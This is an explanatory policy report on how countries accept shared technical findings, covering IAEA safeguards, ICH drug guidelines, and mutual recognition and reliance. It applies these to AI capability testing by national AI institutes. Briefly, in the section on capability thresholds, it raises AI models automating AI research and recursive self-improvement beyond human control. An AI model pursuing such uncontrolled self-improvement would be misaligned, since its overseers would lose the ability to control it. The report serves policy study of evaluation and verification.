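# International precedents for shared technical findings, and what AI capability testing lacks

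## What does it mean for countries to accept a shared technical finding?

Governments routinely act on technical conclusions reached in other countries. A drug regulator reads trial data from hospitals its staff have never visited, and an aviation authority lets an aircraft carry passengers after engineers abroad have examined the design. Four arrangements have supported this for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries have not diverted nuclear material from peaceful use. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) brings drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry together to agree on standards for evidence about new medicines. Bilateral aviation agreements set out when each government will accept the other's certificates. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports what published research shows about the climate.

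Since 2023, several governments have also set up institutes to test advanced AI models. A test result from London or Washington is of limited use elsewhere unless other governments believe it. How they might come to believe it is much less settled than it is for findings about aircraft or uranium.

### Findings and decisions

A finding is a technical conclusion about a fact, such as how much uranium is missing from a store or what an AI model can do. Deciding how to respond to it is a separate step. For example, a roadside breath test gives the same reading on either side of a border, but each country sets its own legal limit, so a driver may be free to go in one country and lose their licence in the other. Governments can share a finding without having to act on it in the same way.

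CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from a Washington think tank, proposed the same split for AI. Shared definitions would give regulators a common scale, and each country would then choose how strict to be, as countries already do for cars and aircraft. The two parts are not fully separate, because someone must first decide what to measure and how much uncertainty to tolerate, and those choices can affect the result.

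### Four ways to use another country's work

Regulators have a fairly settled vocabulary for accepting shared technical findings. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026) sets out definitions taken mostly from the World Health Organization.

Harmonisation means that countries agree to use the same tests, data or formats while each still makes its own decisions. Similarly, several universities might use one entrance examination but decide separately whom to admit.

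Mutual recognition is an agreement by which one country accepts another's test, inspection or certificate as valid for its own purposes. Many countries accept foreign driving licences this way, so visitors do not have to take a second driving test. As a further condition, IMDRF says there should be evidence that the foreign requirements are sufficient to meet the domestic ones.

Reliance is looser than recognition. A government that relies on a foreign result gives it considerable weight but still makes its own decision. Singapore's Health Sciences Authority, for example, shortens its review of a medical device that one of its chosen foreign regulators has already approved, but it can ask for more information and keeps the final decision. IMDRF's scheme treats recognition as a type of reliance in which little or no checking remains. The distinction still matters because a government that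 relies on a foreign result has promised much less than one that recognises it.

Both are usually meant to reduce regulators' workload. The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, concluded that no regulator has the resources to meet all its public health responsibilities alone.

Finally, assessment means judging what existing research shows, without taking new measurements. For example, someone choosing a car might read twenty road tests and write down what the reviewers agree on, without driving any of the cars.

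Real arrangements mix these approaches. The European Union's CE mark, which manufacturers put on products from toys to medical devices, involves harmonisation because it rests on common requirements. It also involves mutual recognition, since every member state must accept a certificate issued by a body in any other member state.

| Arrangement | Subject | Main method | Who decides afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
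| IAEA | Whether a country's nuclear material is accounted for | Inspection by an international body | The IAEA's governing board, the UN Security Council, individual governments |
| ICH | What data a drug application should contain | Harmonisation, with reliance between regulators alongside it | Each drug regulator |
| Bilateral aviation agreements | Whether an aircraft design is airworthy | Mutual recognition and reliance | The aviation authority that receives the certificate |
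| IPCC | What research shows about climate change | Assessment | Each government, alone or in negotiations |

None of the four words describes the IAEA well. Its member states let international inspectors take measurements on their territory, which is rarer and more demanding than accepting another country's paperwork.

### Why governments believe foreign experts

Most officials who receive a technical finding cannot check it themselves. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) examines how such officials decide what to believe and use, drawing on water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. It concludes that information needs to be salient, credible and legitimate at the same time.

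Information is credible if the audience regards it as scientifically plausible and technically adequate. People who cannot judge this themselves look at the process, who took part, and whether the organisation has been right before. Information is salient if it bears on a choice the audience faces and arrives in time. It is legitimate if the audience thinks the process was fair and took their interests and circumstances into account.

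Credibility, relevance and legitimacy do not substitute for one another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a 1990s scientific review, went largely unread by the governments it was meant for because its experts worked on questions those governments were not asking. The founders of the IPCC took great care to make it credible through peer review and close vetting of participants, but it still ran into trouble early on when participants from developing countries questioned how few scientists and perspectives from their regions it included.

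Strengthening one of these properties can also weaken another. Keeping scientists away from officials protects credibility, but the scientists may then answer the wrong question. Including more parties can make the process fairer, but it can also make the science look political to some people. An American national assessment of climate change dealt with this by first having regional groups help set the questions and then having a narrower group of experts do the analysis.

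A follow-up article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), kept the three properties of credibility, salience and legitimacy, and claimed only that efforts that achieve all three are more likely to be effective. That claim rests on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, an article on eruption warnings. But farmers generally want to know when the rain will come, while a government may be much less keen to hear that its most valuable company has built something dangerous. It is harder to say whether the three properties are enough in that situation.

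Mutual recognition comes closer to acceptance, because a government gives up some authority. Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2005), in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*, describe it as a transfer of authority from the country where a product is sold to the country it comes from. They argue that in practice the transfer is always conditional. Governments can adjust how similar the two systems must be beforehand, how automatically a foreign certificate counts, how much it covers, and what checks continue afterwards. Two regulators who hardly know each other might begin with a narrow range of products, keep some of their own tests, and widen the arrangement as they learn more.

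This gives them confidence, which Nicolaidis and Shaffer distinguish from trust. Trust is personal and involves risk, whereas confidence rests on knowing how the other system works. Regulators build confidence through regular exchange, notices of rule changes and mutual monitoring. Most agreements also let either side withdraw recognition if the safeguards fail.

They also draw a distinction that matters for AI. A government can accept another country's rule as equivalent to its own, or it can keep its own rule and accept only the other country's test of whether a product meets it. The 1997 agreement between the United States and the European Union largely took the second approach. Laboratories had to learn each foreign rulebook, and manufacturers still bore the cost of meeting two sets of standards. By 2004 the European Commission had concluded that this form of agreement was unattainable,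 and favoured agreements built on common or equivalent standards.

Such a scheme can stall even after both governments sign it, as the electrical safety part of the 1997 agreement did. No influential American group wanted it to work. The workplace safety regulator was reluctant to accept foreign certification. Manufacturers had little reason to press for it, because they could already sell such equipment in Europe without an outside certificate. The laboratories that the regulator had already approved would only have gained competitors.

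### What a finding about an AI model would be

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. It might be several hundred programming problems, or one long research task that the model carries out with software tools. The score depends heavily on how the tester runs the model. Testers adjust the prompts, tools, computing budget and other conditions to bring out what a model can do, which is called elicitation. A model that fails a task in ten minutes may complete it in ten hours with better tools. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), notes that evaluators may want to estimate a model's best performance or how it would perform in expected real-world use. Two competent laboratories could therefore report different results for the same model without either making a mistake.

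A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a company or government has said it will act. Several AI companies' safety policies include a threshold for automating AI research, though they word it differently. A model that could do the work of AI researchers might help build a stronger successor, which would help build the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, finds it "hard to imagine a world where humanity can maintain control" over that process if it is fully unconstrained (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

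When a company finishes a new model, governments have several reasons to want a single answer on whether it has crossed the threshold. The consequences of crossing it would extend beyond the country where the company is based. A government will also hesitate to restrain its own companies based on a finding that rival governments reject. Finally, a shared answer would spare companies the cost of proving the same point with, in CSIS's illustration, ten metrics for ten jurisdictions.

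One drawback of a shared test is that if it has a blind spot, every institute using it will miss the same problem, while institutes with different methods might catch it. But this is a stronger argument for comparing independent results than for leaving each government to rely only on its own.

Someone also has to set a threshold before anyone can find that a model has crossed it. Governments might agree that a model completed a given set of research tasks under given conditions and still disagree about whether this amounts to automating AI research. The first finding is easier to share because it doesn't require them to agree on a threshold.

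### The national institutes and their Network

Britain and the United States announced the first national AI institutes at a summit in the UK in November 2023. Others followed, and in May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, the US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo launched a network to connect them. Italy and Germany had signed the founding statement, but the member list that the US government announced in September omitted them and added Kenya. The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, which the Network treats as its start date. The ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

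At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes confirmed its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* links the new name to a change of mandate, towards rigorous and comparable evaluation methods. The Network has also run joint tests, in which several institutes evaluated the same models.

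The institutes have also changed their names, which can make the documents confusing. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American body, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), changed from the US AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that same year. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was using the present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), by 12 October. Older work keeps the older label, so NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists a "CAISI" assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026. The same page gives cybersecurity,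 biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks the centre will focus on, and does not mention automated AI research.

### Six questions

The IAEA, the ICH, the aviation authorities and the IPCC do very different work, but the same six questions apply to each of them and to an AI test.

1. What do the testers measure? Everyone knows what a missing kilogram is. "Able to automate AI research" needs a definition before two institutes can test for it.
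2. Who may look? Testers need access to the site, the data or the model, and the owner often has secrets to protect. The results raise a similar difficulty. In San Diego the Network's members left open how much evaluators should publish, because a full account of a method could help someone to reproduce a dangerous capability.
3. Who judges? The people who take a measurement are not always the people who draw the conclusion, and the audience will want to know who chose them.
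4. How does anyone notice that two testers disagree? They have to test the same thing and report it in a comparable form. The Network's members agree that a report should let others repeat the work, but have not agreed how flexible a standard report template should be.
5. Who must act on the result? A finding may bind nobody, trigger a promise that a company made about itself, or oblige a government to respond.
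6. How do the parties correct an error? Withdrawing recognition is simple on paper. Nicolaidis and Shaffer point out that it can be hard in practice once a technology has spread, and give the example of a government trying to stop its citizens from watching foreign satellite television. A model whose files are free to download would raise the same difficulty.

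## How does the IAEA conclude that a country has diverted no nuclear material?

The IAEA sends inspectors to check nuclear material in most of the world's countries. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually have these inspectors in mind. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, nearly every government without nuclear weapons has promised not to build any. The same uranium or plutonium can fuel a power station or a bomb, so the IAEA checks this promise with measurements and inspections, which are called safeguards.

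The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines diversion as taking nuclear material out of peaceful use to make an explosive or "for purposes unknown". Because the definition includes unknown purposes, if 20 kg of plutonium is missing, inspectors do not have to show who took it or why.

The IAEA accepts that absolute assurance is impossible, so it does not claim to prove that no nuclear material is missing. Each year it looks for signs of diversion in each country and reports whether it found any. The value of a clean report depends on how likely the inspectors were to notice a diversion if there had been one.

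### The yearly cycle

The process starts with a safeguards agreement between a country and the IAEA. For countries without nuclear weapons, the template is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known to specialists by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Agreements that follow it are called comprehensive because they cover all nuclear material in all of a country's peaceful activities, including material the government has not declared.

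The government then tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has. Plant operators keep records of their stock, and a national authority sends reports to the IAEA. The government also has to supply the design of each plant, starting as soon as it decides to build one. Inspectors use the drawings to choose where to take measurements, and later to check that nobody has added a pipe.

The IAEA draws up a yearly plan of visits and other checks for each country. During a visit, inspectors compare the operator's records with the government's reports, count items, and weigh or measure some of them, but rarely all. For fresh reactor fuel, one example in the glossary is to count every item and then test enough of them to have a 50% chance of catching a gross defect, such as a dummy with no uranium in it. A dummy that stays in place through three independent checks of this kind has a one in eight chance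 of escaping all of them.

Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it, and a camera records whether anyone has moved it. As long as the seal and the footage are intact, inspectors can trust their last measurement of what is inside. They call this continuity of knowledge. If it is lost, they have to try to find the material and measure it again.

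These precautions are meant to guard against an operator falsifying the books, replacing fuel with dummies, or borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. To detect borrowing, inspectors can visit several plants at once.

Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the cloths to a laboratory. Handling uranium or plutonium leaves particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across, which are very hard to remove completely. If a country has declared only low-enriched uranium at a plant, a single particle of highly enriched uranium there gives inspectors reason to ask questions.

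Analysts in Vienna combine the inspection results with satellite images, trade records, scientific publications and information from other governments, and follow up anything that does not fit. The Secretariat, the IAEA's professional staff, then draws a conclusion for each country and presents these conclusions in the annual Safeguards Implementation Report. The report goes to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries. The Board decides whether a country has broken its agreement and whether to report it to the UN Security Council.

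### How to count plutonium

Material accountancy is the basic method of safeguards, and it works much like stocktaking in a shop. For each area of a plant and each period, the operator and the inspectors calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships out 280 kg. According to its records, 520 kg should remain. If the year-end measurement gives 517 kg, then 3 kg is unaccounted for. Some may be stuck inside the equipment, some may have gone out with the waste, and the scales may be slightly off, so the gap does not mean that somebody took it. The unaccounted-for amount can also be negative, when a plant seems to have gained plutonium.

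The IAEA judges amounts of nuclear material against a significant quantity, the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. For uranium below 20%, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because someone would have to enrich the uranium further first. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* warns against reading these amounts as the minimum for a bomb, since they include an allowance for material a bomb-maker would lose in processing.

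The IAEA also considers how quickly each material could be made into bomb components. It estimates that a country with everything else ready could do this in 7 to 10 days with plutonium metal, one to three weeks with pure plutonium compounds, and one to three months with the plutonium in spent fuel. Low-enriched uranium would take three months to a year. Inspectors therefore need to check separated plutonium much more often than fresh power-station fuel.

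Agreements based on INFCIRC/153 require the IAEA to state the amount of material unaccounted for and the limits of accuracy of that amount. A 3 kg shortfall could easily be measurement error if the measurements are accurate only to within 5 kg, but probably not if they are accurate to within 100 grams.

The usual targets are a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 95% chance of catching a real loss. Let σ (sigma) be the standard deviation of the calculated shortfall, a measure of how far it typically strays from the truth through measurement error alone. When nothing is missing, the shortfall will exceed 1.645σ only 5% of the time, so inspectors can set the alarm at that level. A real loss of exactly 1.645σ would then set it off only half the time, because errors in either direction are equally likely. To be caught 95% of the time, the loss has to be larger by another 1.645σ:

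smallest loss caught 95% of the time = 1.645σ + 1.645σ ≈ 3.3σ

For that loss to be 8 kg, σ can be no more than about 2.4 kg (8 ÷ 3.29).

Inspectors could catch smaller losses by lowering the alarm level, but they would also raise more false alarms. Lyman (2005) argued in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* that the IAEA should accept more false alarms, as airline passengers did after the September 2001 attacks. But a false alarm about nuclear material puts a government under suspicion of building a bomb, whereas one at an airport delays someone by a few minutes. An AI institute testing whether a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research would face a similar choice between missing a model that has crossed it and wrongly delaying one that has not.

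### Why accounting is not enough at a large plant

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium. Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year, containing roughly 7,500 kg of plutonium. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, drew on a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The IAEA expected to measure the plutonium passing through such a plant with an uncertainty of about 1%. At Rokkasho that is about 75 kg a year, about 30 times the 2.4 kg that the 8 kg target allows. With one stocktake a year, the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect would be 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities.

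To bring that down to 8 kg with one stocktake a year, the error would have to fall from 1% to about 0.03%. Lyman saw little sign of progress. The IAEA's expected uncertainty for a reprocessing plant was the same in 2001 as in 1990.

More frequent stocktaking helps. In one week only about 150 kg of plutonium would pass through the plant, so a 1% measurement error would be 1.5 kg. Leaving aside errors in measuring what is still inside the plant, inspectors could then reliably detect a sudden loss of about 5 kg. However, a full stocktake of a large plant takes about a week, so doing one every week would leave no time to operate. Operators can instead estimate the contents of tanks and pipes while the plant is running, but those estimates also have errors. Weekly checks can also miss slow theft. Somebody who took 160 grams a week would have 8 kg within a year without setting off a weekly alarm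 designed to detect a 5 kg loss.

Real plants have produced large discrepancies. At a fuel factory in Tokai-mura, Japan, powder stuck to the inside of the equipment, and by 1994 about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for. The operator's instruments could measure the stuck powder only to within about 15%, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. It asked the operator to cut open the equipment and measure the powder directly. The operator resisted until an advocacy group made the dispute public, then spent $100 million cleaning and replacing equipment. By November 1996, it had reduced the unaccounted-for amount to less than 10 kg.

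A broken pipe at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The plant's own safeguards accountants gave the first warning in March 2005, eight months after the leak began, which would have been far too late to stop someone who wanted the plutonium for a bomb. Euratom, the European body responsible for safeguards at the plant, had its own access to the data, but Lyman found no indication that its inspectors noticed any sooner.

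Lyman was arguing for stricter controls, and his examples come from older plants, some of which had decades of badly recorded waste. But the basic difficulty applies to any large plant, however new or well run, because a fixed percentage error covers more plutonium as a plant gets bigger, while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same.

The IAEA therefore adds other evidence at these plants. Cameras watch the places where plutonium could leave, instruments track the liquid level in the tanks, and inspectors check the pipework against the design. These measures can give good reason to think that nobody removed plutonium even when the accounts cannot show that it is all there. But the combined judgement has no single error rate, unlike the accounting result. It also depends on help from the operator and the government, and a government that wanted to cheat would be much less helpful. Lyman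 notes that members of the team behind the Rokkasho system named full cooperation between the IAEA, Japan and the operator as the most important reason for its success.

### How the IAEA checks its laboratories

The IAEA has its own laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and sends samples to more than twenty others in its member countries. Spreading the work makes it harder for an accused government to blame the result on one hostile laboratory, but it also requires the IAEA to know whether all the laboratories measure well.

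To join, a laboratory must first qualify by analysing test samples. After that, the IAEA mixes control samples of known composition with the real ones without telling the laboratory which are which. Real samples carry a code in place of the country's name, so an analyst cannot favour or penalise a particular country. For environmental samples, the IAEA sends cloths from the same place to more than one laboratory and checks whether the results agree. For samples of fuel or plutonium, it can also compare the laboratory's result with the operator's measurement.

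The IAEA publishes target values for the uncertainty that a competent laboratory should achieve with each measurement method in routine work. Operators and inspectors can refer to these values when they dispute a measurement. A difference smaller than the targets allow for may need no explanation, but a larger one probably means that at least one of them has made a mistake.

### Material that nobody declared

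Inspectors can accurately measure the material a country declares and still miss a secret programme in buildings they don't visit. Before 1991 Iraq was a member of the NPT with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared reactor fuel in order. After the Gulf War the Security Council gave them far wider access, and they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that were not on their list. The declared fuel was still there, so the IAEA's reports about it had been accurate, but they gave almost no indication of whether Iraq was trying to build a bomb.

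North Korea was the first country whose false declaration the IAEA detected through laboratory analysis. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single experiment in 1990. One form of plutonium decays into another element, americium, at a known rate. Separating the plutonium removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the separation took place. The inspectors' samples indicated several separations over several years, and the waste did not match the plutonium North Korea had shown them. American satellite photographs also showed what looked like two hidden waste sites.

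The IAEA asked to visit the two sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board found it in non-compliance in April and reported it to the Security Council, which urged North Korea to reconsider but did not impose sanctions. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The IAEA had shown that the declaration was wrong, but without access to the waste it could not determine how much plutonium North Korea had.

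The IAEA began a programme in 1993 to get better at finding undeclared material, and this led to a model Additional Protocol in 1997. A country can sign the protocol on top of its comprehensive agreement. It must then report on more of its nuclear activities, including uranium mines, and let inspectors visit more places, often at a day's notice or less.

With the protocol, the IAEA may be able to conclude that *all* of a country's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, which it calls the broader conclusion. Otherwise, it can conclude this only about *declared* material. Similarly, an auditor could confirm every bank account that a company has disclosed, or could also search for hidden accounts and report finding none. Reporting that there were no hidden accounts is much more informative, but its reliability depends partly on how well the auditor searched. The IAEA's *Drawing safeguards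 conclusions* gives the rules for each kind of agreement.

| Agreement | Strongest conclusion available |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement with Additional Protocol | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement only | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Agreement covering listed items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | The listed material and facilities remained in peaceful activities |
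| Voluntary agreement (the five nuclear powers recognised in the NPT) | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreement allows |
| No agreement in force | None |

According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), which draws on the latest implementation report, for 2025, the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion for 75 countries and is still working towards it for another 63 that have both agreements in force. For 2024, the IAEA reported that it had drawn the broader conclusion for 75 countries and a conclusion covering only declared material for 61.

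A country can lack the broader conclusion for reasons other than suspicion. Ukraine currently lacks it because the war prevents inspectors from verifying some of its material, though the IAEA found no sign of a proliferation concern there. The IAEA also no longer draws any conclusion for a group of countries that have very little nuclear material and have kept an outdated version of their agreements, because the old text limits what inspectors can check.

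The distinction between declared and undeclared material would also matter for AI, because a government institute that tests the model a company hands over learns nothing about a stronger model the company has not disclosed.

### Is it fair to inspect countries differently?

Until the 1990s, the IAEA based its inspections mostly on the type of plant and the amount of nuclear material. It assumed that any country might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon, whatever else it knew about that country. This approach was simple and even-handed, but inspectors went mainly to countries with large civil nuclear industries, such as Japan and Canada, and learned little about possible activities elsewhere.

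Under the state-level concept, which the IAEA first described by that name in its report for 2004, it looks at the country as a whole. Analysts work out the technical routes by which the country could obtain enough material for a weapon, and then plan checks along those routes. One route might start with spent fuel that the country has declared and end in a secret workshop that makes plutonium metal. The IAEA also considers six factors:

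- the kind of safeguards agreement and the latest conclusion
- the country's nuclear industry and technical abilities
- the quality of its national accounting system
- whether certain measures, such as short-notice inspections, are possible there
- how well it cooperates
- the IAEA's past experience in the country.

Countries with the broader conclusion can then have fewer inspections at some of their plants.

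Russia and several developing countries objected in the early 2010s. They worried that the IAEA would act on intelligence from rival governments, and that "cooperation" would come to mean being on good terms with the West. The individual plans are also internal documents, so a government cannot compare its treatment with that of other countries.

The IAEA's annual report for 2000 evaluated how far inspections had met their targets for quantity and timeliness. FDD (2017), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, complained that later reports contained less and less of this evaluation and more about money. Without it, a government that reads that a country diverted no material has little idea how thorough the inspections were.

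The IAEA replies that it uses only the six factors and assesses them objectively from factual information. When it analyses routes to a weapon, it considers what is technically possible and does not judge what a government intends. It consults each country about the inspections, and it maintains that the method gives it no new rights. When it explained the concept to its Board, the IAEA (2014) included a section on how it would keep its work consistent and non-discriminatory.

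This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the method is biased by design. It is less convincing on secrecy, since outsiders cannot check whether the staff apply the factors evenly. But publishing detailed plans would show a country that wanted to cheat where inspectors were not going to look. The IAEA could publish how often it met its targets across groups of countries without revealing any single plan.

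Part of the unfairness comes from the NPT, not the method. Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States each offer a list of eligible facilities, and the IAEA picks some of them to safeguard, while countries without nuclear weapons must put all their nuclear material in peaceful use under safeguards.

### When a powerful government disagrees

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, while the United States was accusing it of restarting its nuclear weapons programme. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had done so. Documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger were fakes. The aluminium tubes that American officials had linked to uranium enrichment were probably for rockets.

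Nine days later, Vice-President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong, and pointed out that the IAEA had underestimated Iraq before. The invasion began that week. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and that the group had found no concerted effort to restart it.

The IAEA was right, but its failure before 1991 had given Cheney an easy reason to dismiss it. By 2003 the IAEA had a new protocol and new methods, and its inspectors had far more access in Iraq than in the 1980s, so its old record was a poor guide to its reliability. A government looking for reasons to disbelieve a finding could still cite that record. The United States also had its own intelligence agencies and did not need the IAEA's agreement to act.

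### Iran since June 2025

For more than a year, the IAEA has been unable to reach a finding on the nuclear material that matters most in Iran. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, sent to the Board on 31 May 2025, IAEA staff concluded that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for nuclear material at three undeclared sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. They judged that the sites had belonged to a secret, organised programme that ran until the early 2000s. The director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board in June that without Iran's help the IAEA could not provide assurance that the country's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful.

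On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and the IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June. That morning Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities. According to the IAEA, the attacks continued until 24 June and included American strikes on three facilities on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA.

The IAEA estimated that Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing began. This uranium contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. It is close to weapons grade, so Iran would need relatively little further enrichment to use it in a bomb.

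Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, as Grossi told the Board that November (IAEA, 2025). Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones. A new war began on 28 February 2026. It brought further strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. In June the Board demanded access and an account of the uranium but did not refer Iran to the Security Council (Associated Press, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access to nuclear sites*, 2026). The implementation report presented that month contained no conclusion for 2025 about the material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities.

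The IAEA board referred Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, called the referral the first in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight abstentions. Iran's ambassador said that the American and Israeli strikes had made safe access to the sites "materially impossible". In a joint statement quoted in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran, Russia and China argued that the referral had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter.

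That objection was to the decision to refer Iran, and it offered no other account of where the uranium was. In 2006, after the previous referral, the Security Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions, with Russia and China voting in favour. In 2026 both opposed acting, and either can veto a resolution. The IAEA's technical case for concern had hardly weakened, since the agency had lost track of uranium close to weapons grade, but the Council's permanent members no longer wanted to act together.

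By November the position was worse in some respects. The IAEA admitted in a confidential report of 13 November that it did not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it contained nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 19 November 2026). Britain, France, Germany and the United States told the Board that Grossi had said there was no technical reason inspectors could not go in. This contradicts what Iran's ambassador said in September.

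Inspectors could investigate that disagreement by visiting the sites, but they need Iran's permission. President Masoud Pezeshkian has said Iran is willing to accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. Until inspectors return, the IAEA has an opening figure for the enriched uranium but no closing one, so it cannot calculate how much is missing. If they return, they will have to find and measure the material again, and some of it may be under rubble or in places Iran has never declared.

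## Why do drug regulators accept the same data and still decide separately?

The IAEA sends its own inspectors to measure uranium, but drug regulators rarely run clinical trials. The company that wants to sell a new medicine pays for the trials, collects the results and sends them to each regulator. One trial may include patients from dozens of countries. Each regulator then reviews much the same evidence and makes its own decision.

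Researchers most often compare decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which advises the European Commission on approving drugs for the whole European Union. In the 1980s, American, European and Japanese regulators asked for different tests, so companies repeated experiments on animals and people to satisfy each regulator. Regulators and drug industry associations from the three places set up the ICH in 1990 to reduce this duplication.

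The ICH had produced more than 60 guidelines by 2020 (Lindstrom, Bonelli and Szepessy, *Introduction to the ICH guideline development process*, 2020), on subjects from animal testing to the shelf life of pills. In June 2026 it had 25 members and 43 observers (Swissmedic, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, 2026). The ICH settles what evidence a company should produce, and each regulator decides whether that evidence is good enough. The ICH itself runs no trials, employs no inspectors and approves no drugs.

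### From proposal to national rule

The ICH's guideline on good clinical practice, E6, sets standards for trials on people. It covers how doctors obtain patients' consent, what the trial plan must contain, and how hospitals keep records and report side effects. GaBI Online's *ICH adopts good clinical practice guideline for clinical trials* explains that the guideline is meant to help regulators accept trial data from one another's countries. The OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system does something similar for chemical safety tests.

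| Step | What happens | Date for E6(R3) |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | The ICH's members choose the topic | June 2019 |
| 1 | A working group of regulators and industry experts writes a draft | 2019 to 2023 |
| 2 | The members endorse the draft, then the regulators do so separately | May 2023 |
| 3 | Each regulator consults people in its region, and the group revises the text | 2023 to 2024 |
| 4 | The regulators adopt the final version | January 2025 |
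| 5 | Each regulator puts it into effect at home | From July 2025 |

The working group decides by consensus, so a regulator that strongly objects can delay a text. Industry experts help with the drafting, but only the regulators' experts sign off on the version produced in step 3, and only regulators vote to adopt it at step 4.

National differences return at Step 5. E6(R3) took effect in the EU on 23 July 2025, according to EMA's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*. *FDA Publishes ICH E6(R3)* (Bieze, 2025) reports that the FDA published it that September, but as guidance without the force of law. An annex on newer kinds of trial, such as those that patients take part in from home, was not ready until June 2026 and will apply in the EU from January 2027.

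The main text took five and a half years from the choice of topic to adoption. That is tolerable for a guideline on keeping hospital records, but a standard for testing AI models would go out of date several times in that period.

### One application, many populations

Since the early 2000s, companies have been able to arrange an application in the same way for every ICH regulator. The Common Technical Document has five parts:

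1. forms and proposed labels, which differ from country to country
2. summaries of the evidence
3. how the company makes the drug and checks its quality
4. laboratory and animal studies
5. trials on people.

The format standardizes where a company puts its evidence and where a reviewer can find it, but not how large a benefit has to be. Regulators can therefore adopt it without giving up any authority, which helps explain why it has spread so far. *Current Regulatory Requirements for Biosimilars in Six Member Countries of BRICS-TM* found that regulators in all six emerging economies it studied accept the electronic version. Most of them still review the whole file themselves.

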